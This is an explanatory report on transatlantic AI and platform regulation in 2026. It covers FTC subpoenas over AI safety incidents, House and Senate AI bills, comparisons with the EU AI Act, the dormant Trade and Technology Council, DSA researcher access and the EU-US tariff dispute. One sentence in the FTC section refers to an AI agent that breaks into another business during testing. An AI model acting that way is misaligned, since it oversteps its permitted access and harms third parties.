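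The Federal Trade Commission has been using its much older consumer-protection power. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

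This is the adaptation of old law that Engler described in 2023, and it has the limits he expected. Consumer-protection law has no provision on how a company should contain a model during testing. The FTC would have to show that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, which is an awkward basis for a case about an agent that breaks into another business.

### Bills in Congress and the November election

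Congress has not passed a law on general-purpose models, but it has more serious proposals than it did in 2023. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would report to a federal center for AI standards on safety incidents and their efforts to reduce risk. The center would also license independent auditors. The draft would preempt state laws for three years but, unlike the 2025 moratorium, would replace them with federal rules.

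Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner followed with a Senate bill on 24 September. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January.

Democrats won both chambers in November. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated that they could end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, and judged strong AI legislation "much more likely". Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, reported that the new members were already preparing a series of bills. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that her party could not wait until the 2028 election to deliver.

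The president can still veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and by Hashim's figures the Democrats would fall well short. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to proceed. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects these constraints to favor light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are both possible, but she expects the patchwork of American rules to survive.

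### How close the two systems have come

The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the state laws are moving the US toward rules comparable to the AI Act, and that the House draft would move it further in that direction. Both the draft and the Act define which AI they cover, require safety checks before release and make companies report serious incidents. The Center considers the American draft more burdensome because an independent assessor would do the checks, while the EU accepts a company's own declaration.

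That comparison relies mostly on the wrong part of the AI Act. Self-declaration is in the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, while general-purpose models have their own chapter. The center concedes that the fit is imperfect. The state laws look closer in some ways to the systemic-risk rules, since both single out the largest developers, who are expected to assess severe risks and report incidents. A company can probably reuse much of its California compliance work to comply with the EU rules. But the three states have nothing like the Commission's power to evaluate a model and pull it from the market.

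The federal government pulled models from the market in 2026, while the Commission had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. But American companies can't easily find out what would trigger such an order. In November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). EU law sets out the steps of its procedure and gives the company a chance to offer a remedy. The two systems remain far apart on this point, and a future president could change the American practice without asking Congress.

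Nagrath objects to the EU's approach for a different reason. She argues that the Act's costs fall mainly on American companies, which supply most of the models Europeans use, and that fines based on worldwide turnover could far exceed these companies' AI revenue. Microsoft's AI business, for instance, brought in less than 5% of its turnover. Chinese competitors sell little in Europe and so pay little. The concern about turnover is reasonable for a diversified company, but the 7% maximum fine she cites is for banned uses of AI, and the limit for general-purpose models is 3%. American companies bear most of the burden mainly because they are the leading suppliers, and the Act imposes the same duties on any Chinese provider that enters the market.

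The American measures do little to help the developer of the cover-letter screener. The state laws are about catastrophic risk, and the export controls and the FTC inquiry concern the model companies' own conduct. If an American supplier won't provide enough information to explain why an applicant got a low score, the European developer has to rely on the AI Act and its contract with the supplier.

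## Online platforms and transatlantic cooperation

Online platforms were Engler's second-biggest concern, after automated decisions about people. The EU was beginning to apply the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms handle content and risk, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which governs how the largest companies treat their rivals. The US had no counterpart to either. In his Brookings paper, Engler saw no consensus forming in Washington about what a platform law should do.

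Engler expected the gap to matter more as other services became platforms. His examples included online schools, job sites, securities exchanges and the software that multinational companies use to monitor staff. A vendor can sell a separate European version of its hiring software fairly cheaply, but a platform connects users across borders, so it usually has more trouble following different rules in different places, though he did not think this impossible.

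One platform could also fall under two sets of EU rules. The DSA covers the recommender system that a large job site uses to choose which vacancies each visitor sees. If the site also ranks applicants for employers, the AI Act's high-risk rules cover that ranking, and in the US the EEOC may scrutinize it too. LinkedIn, which the Commission designated as a very large platform in April 2023, could face this overlap. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the two sets of duties will work together.

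Engler recommended that the US pass a platform law that took account of the DSA and DMA. His interim plan for joint documentation covered recommender systems and the algorithms that run platforms' networks. He also wanted the EU to let American researchers join the studies of large platforms that the DSA would make possible. In return, he wanted the US to open its planned national AI research resource to Europeans if it was built.

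### The cooperation Engler wanted to build on

The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021. The two governments agreed there on three AI projects, which Engler counted among the forum's most concrete results:

- **Measuring trustworthy AI.** In a Joint Roadmap of December 2022, the governments committed to develop common terms and a shared collection of metrics and methods, to coordinate their work in international standards bodies, and to track emerging risks and harmful incidents together.
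- **Privacy-enhancing technologies.** These allow analysis of large datasets while limiting what it reveals about individuals. Hospitals can train a shared model, for example, without sending patients' records to one another. The governments agreed to a pilot in health and medicine.
- **AI and the workforce.** The Commission and the White House Council of Economic Advisers wrote a joint study. They warned that AI might displace skilled workers whom automation had not threatened before, and recommended funding for job transitions and for agencies that check hiring algorithms.

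Common terms are useful because a European regulator can't rely on an American robustness test if the two sides mean different things by "robustness". Engler called the roadmap's measures "sensible first steps" but cautioned that they "do not commit to much beyond that". The roadmap didn't require either government to change a rule. The TTC offered no clear path to cooperation on platforms beyond exchanging information.

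Engler's final recommendation was to share more knowledge. He argued that the EU should open its standards work to foreign experts and the public, and make the finished standards free. Companies had to pay for the standards, even though meeting them would be the surest way to comply with the AI Act. He also recommended that the EU publish results from its trial audits and its regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

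Engler suggested that both governments invest in research on responsible AI and in open-source tools for building it, and he considered the tools more valuable. He thought direct exchanges between regulators in the same field mattered most. He also proposed a joint plan to encourage a market for AI assurance, in which specialist firms test and audit other companies' systems. The UK was already trying to encourage such a market.

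| Proposal | Result by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US platform law | Not achieved | Congress has passed only narrow laws |
| Joint documentation of recommender systems | Not achieved | No such project in the TTC's last joint statement |
| American access to DSA research | Achieved in law | US universities can apply to study risks in the EU |
| Open and free standards | Partly achieved | A 2024 court ruling opened access on request |
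| Results from sandboxes | Delayed | Deadline for opening sandboxes moved to August 2027 |
| Joint research and open-source tools | Partly achieved | Joint research projects set milestones in 2024 |
| Exchanges between regulators | Barely started | One dialogue between AI bodies, agreed in 2024 |
| Market for AI assurance | No joint plan | Illinois requires audits under its own law |

### The end of the TTC's meetings

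The TTC stayed active for a year after Engler's paper. In January 2024 its ministers endorsed a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to a European Commission factsheet (2024). They met again in Leuven, Belgium, that April, and the Office of the US Trade Representative published the results in the *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The governments had updated their list of AI terms with agreed definitions and set milestones for joint research on extreme weather, energy and emergency response. That research applied AI to public problems, whereas Engler had mainly wanted tools for making AI itself more responsible. The statement contains nothing about the privacy pilot or a market for assurance.

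The EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute also agreed in Leuven to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and future trends. This only partly met Engler's request, which was for US regulators, such as the agencies that oversee hiring and lending, to talk to their European counterparts. The American institute was not a regulator and could not compel companies to act.

The ministers have not met since. They had planned to spend the rest of 2024 asking companies and other groups what the TTC should become, but Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. In *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, the Polish research institute PISM judged that his administration would probably ignore the TTC rather than abolish it. The TTC had already missed a meeting due in late 2024 or early 2025. By May 2025, the French think tank Institut Montaigne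 considered it "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank* (2025).

The TTC was easy to abandon because its commitments were voluntary. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* credits the six meetings with connecting senior officials and their staffs, but finds few groundbreaking results. Engler had called the TTC an early success, which was fair for the AI projects in 2023, but he was relying on a forum that either government could stop attending.

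### How researchers get platform data

The DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask the platform directly for material that is already public, such as posts. For internal data they need a regulator's approval. European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, which has accepted applications since 29 October 2025. The application has to explain why the project needs the data and how the team will protect it.
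2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the application, normally within 80 working days.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request and specifies how the researchers will get access. It may choose a secure system that lets them analyze the data without taking a copy.
4. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets.

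Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that universities anywhere in the world can apply, but the research must concern risks in the EU. An American team could use the procedure to study how Instagram affects teenagers in Spain, but not for a study limited to teenagers in Ohio.

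An American university has no home regulator in the EU, so it applies to the platform's home regulator, which for many large American platforms is in Ireland. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, accepts direct applications but encourages researchers based in the EU to apply through their own countries' regulators, because it expects a large number of applications (*Article 40 DSA*, 2025). If personal data will leave the EU, the regulator must also specify a lawful way to transfer it.

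Joining a European team is another option, and the closest to what Engler proposed. An application can name any number of researchers, but each must meet the conditions. Approved researchers may not share the data with anyone not named in the application, including peer reviewers, and adding a colleague later requires a new application.

The right to apply does not guarantee usable data. The Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok partly over researchers' access to public material. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and that October the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant remaining legal, technical and organizational barriers. Still, the EU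 statute now offers American researchers a way to study American companies, and they have no comparable right under US federal law.

### What the US did instead of a platform law

Congress has passed no counterpart to the DSA or DMA. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The broader Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms reduce harms to minors, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 but stalled in the House.

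American courts and state officials have sometimes reached results similar to Europe's. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, compares Meta's settlement in California over teenagers' use of social media with the Commission's findings against Meta and TikTok. He also notes that antitrust officials on both sides of the Atlantic won similar victories over Google's app store. These cases narrow the gap between EU and US practice for a few companies, but they don't create the general duties Engler thought the US needed, which would require platforms to assess risks and open their data.

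### Access to standards and sandbox results

The EU Court of Justice moved toward Engler's position on standards in March 2024. Two nonprofit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect copyright. The court overturned the refusal because harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for withholding them.

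The same reasoning should apply to harmonised standards under the AI Act. But the case was about a request for documents held by the Commission, and the court did not order the standards bodies to publish their whole catalogue for free. It also did not open the drafting process to foreign experts. Most of the AI standards are unfinished, so companies have little to request.

Sandbox results will take longer. The AI Act originally required each member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027. National authorities must publish annual reports or summaries, starting a year after a sandbox opens. A country that opens its sandbox at the deadline may have no results to share until August 2028.

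### How platform rules became a trade dispute

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that treated foreign fines and regulations on American technology companies as possible grounds for tariffs. Two months later the Commission imposed the first DMA fines, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. In *Time To Deliver*, Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) found it noteworthy that the Commission published its rules on research access shortly before the 1 August deadline in trade talks with the US.

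The talks produced a joint statement that August, in which both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that it had not put the DSA or DMA up for negotiation. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved the tariff deal by 440 votes to 151. Stan (2026) observed in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the future of the two laws was still unresolved. The EU's member states gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026).

 

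The dispute grew worse in July, when members of Congress urged Trump to open a trade investigation into both laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for steering users of its search engine and app store toward its own services. The US Trade Representative warned that the fine made the trade deal less certain, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

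The next day Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF", Superville and Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. He had begun using Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 to impose new tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down his largest ones. The law allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". A finding that the DMA discriminates against American companies could give him a legal basis for more tariffs.

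The main American objections are that the EU's laws burden American companies in particular and that the DSA threatens free speech. Five of the first six companies the Commission designated as DMA gatekeepers were American, and the sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. On free speech, House Republicans argue that platforms often apply one content policy worldwide, so European pressure to remove posts can limit what Americans read and write. This is an objection to the Brussels effect that Engler described.

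In April 2024 Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner overseeing the Digital Services Act, joined American ministers at the Trade and Technology Council meeting in Leuven. In December 2025 the State Department barred him and four other Europeans from the US over what it called censorship.

EU officials reply that the laws apply to every company that does business in Europe, wherever it is based. According to AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also played down the difference between the two systems, arguing that American courts end up doing some of the policing. Echikson and Bologa (2026) report in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* that House Democrats have sided with the EU on speech, rejecting the Republicans' claims and defending European governments' reasons for regulating illegal content.

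The DSA cases against AliExpress and TikTok weaken the charge that the EU pursues only American companies, although the DMA applies mainly to American companies because of their size. The objection that the DSA restricts speech has some basis, because its duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is vaguer than a duty to remove illegal posts. But the EU fined X for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers, not for the opinions it allowed.

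Scott thinks the deeper problem is distrust, much of which he traces to Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland in early 2026. He considers cooperation on platforms a "non-starter" for now, even where officials privately agree. The governments are still talking about trade, which EU ministers discussed with the US Trade Representative on 30 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). The tariffs Washington proposed that month, described in EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners*, concern excess manufacturing capacity, not platform law.

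### Cooperation in other forums

Some of the TTC's work on measurement continues in a network of government AI institutes, which the US and the EU helped found in November 2024. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models, but the network has no power over companies and does not cover platforms or hiring software. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network later removed the word from its own name.

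Efforts to secure firmer commitments have either gone ahead without the United States or failed. In autumn 2026, France proposed that the G7 coordinate safety evaluations and share information about incidents through a high-level working group. Echikson and Bologa report that the Trump administration blocked the plan.

France then gathered a smaller group. Signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November, but the US government did not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

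Finland and Norway have proposed a body to monitor AI, and the EU backs the idea, according to issue 112 of the *EU AI Act Newsletter* (October 2026). Such a body would need information from the American companies that build most of the leading models. Without the US government's support, it would depend on those companies' cooperation or on what the Commission can demand under the AI Act.
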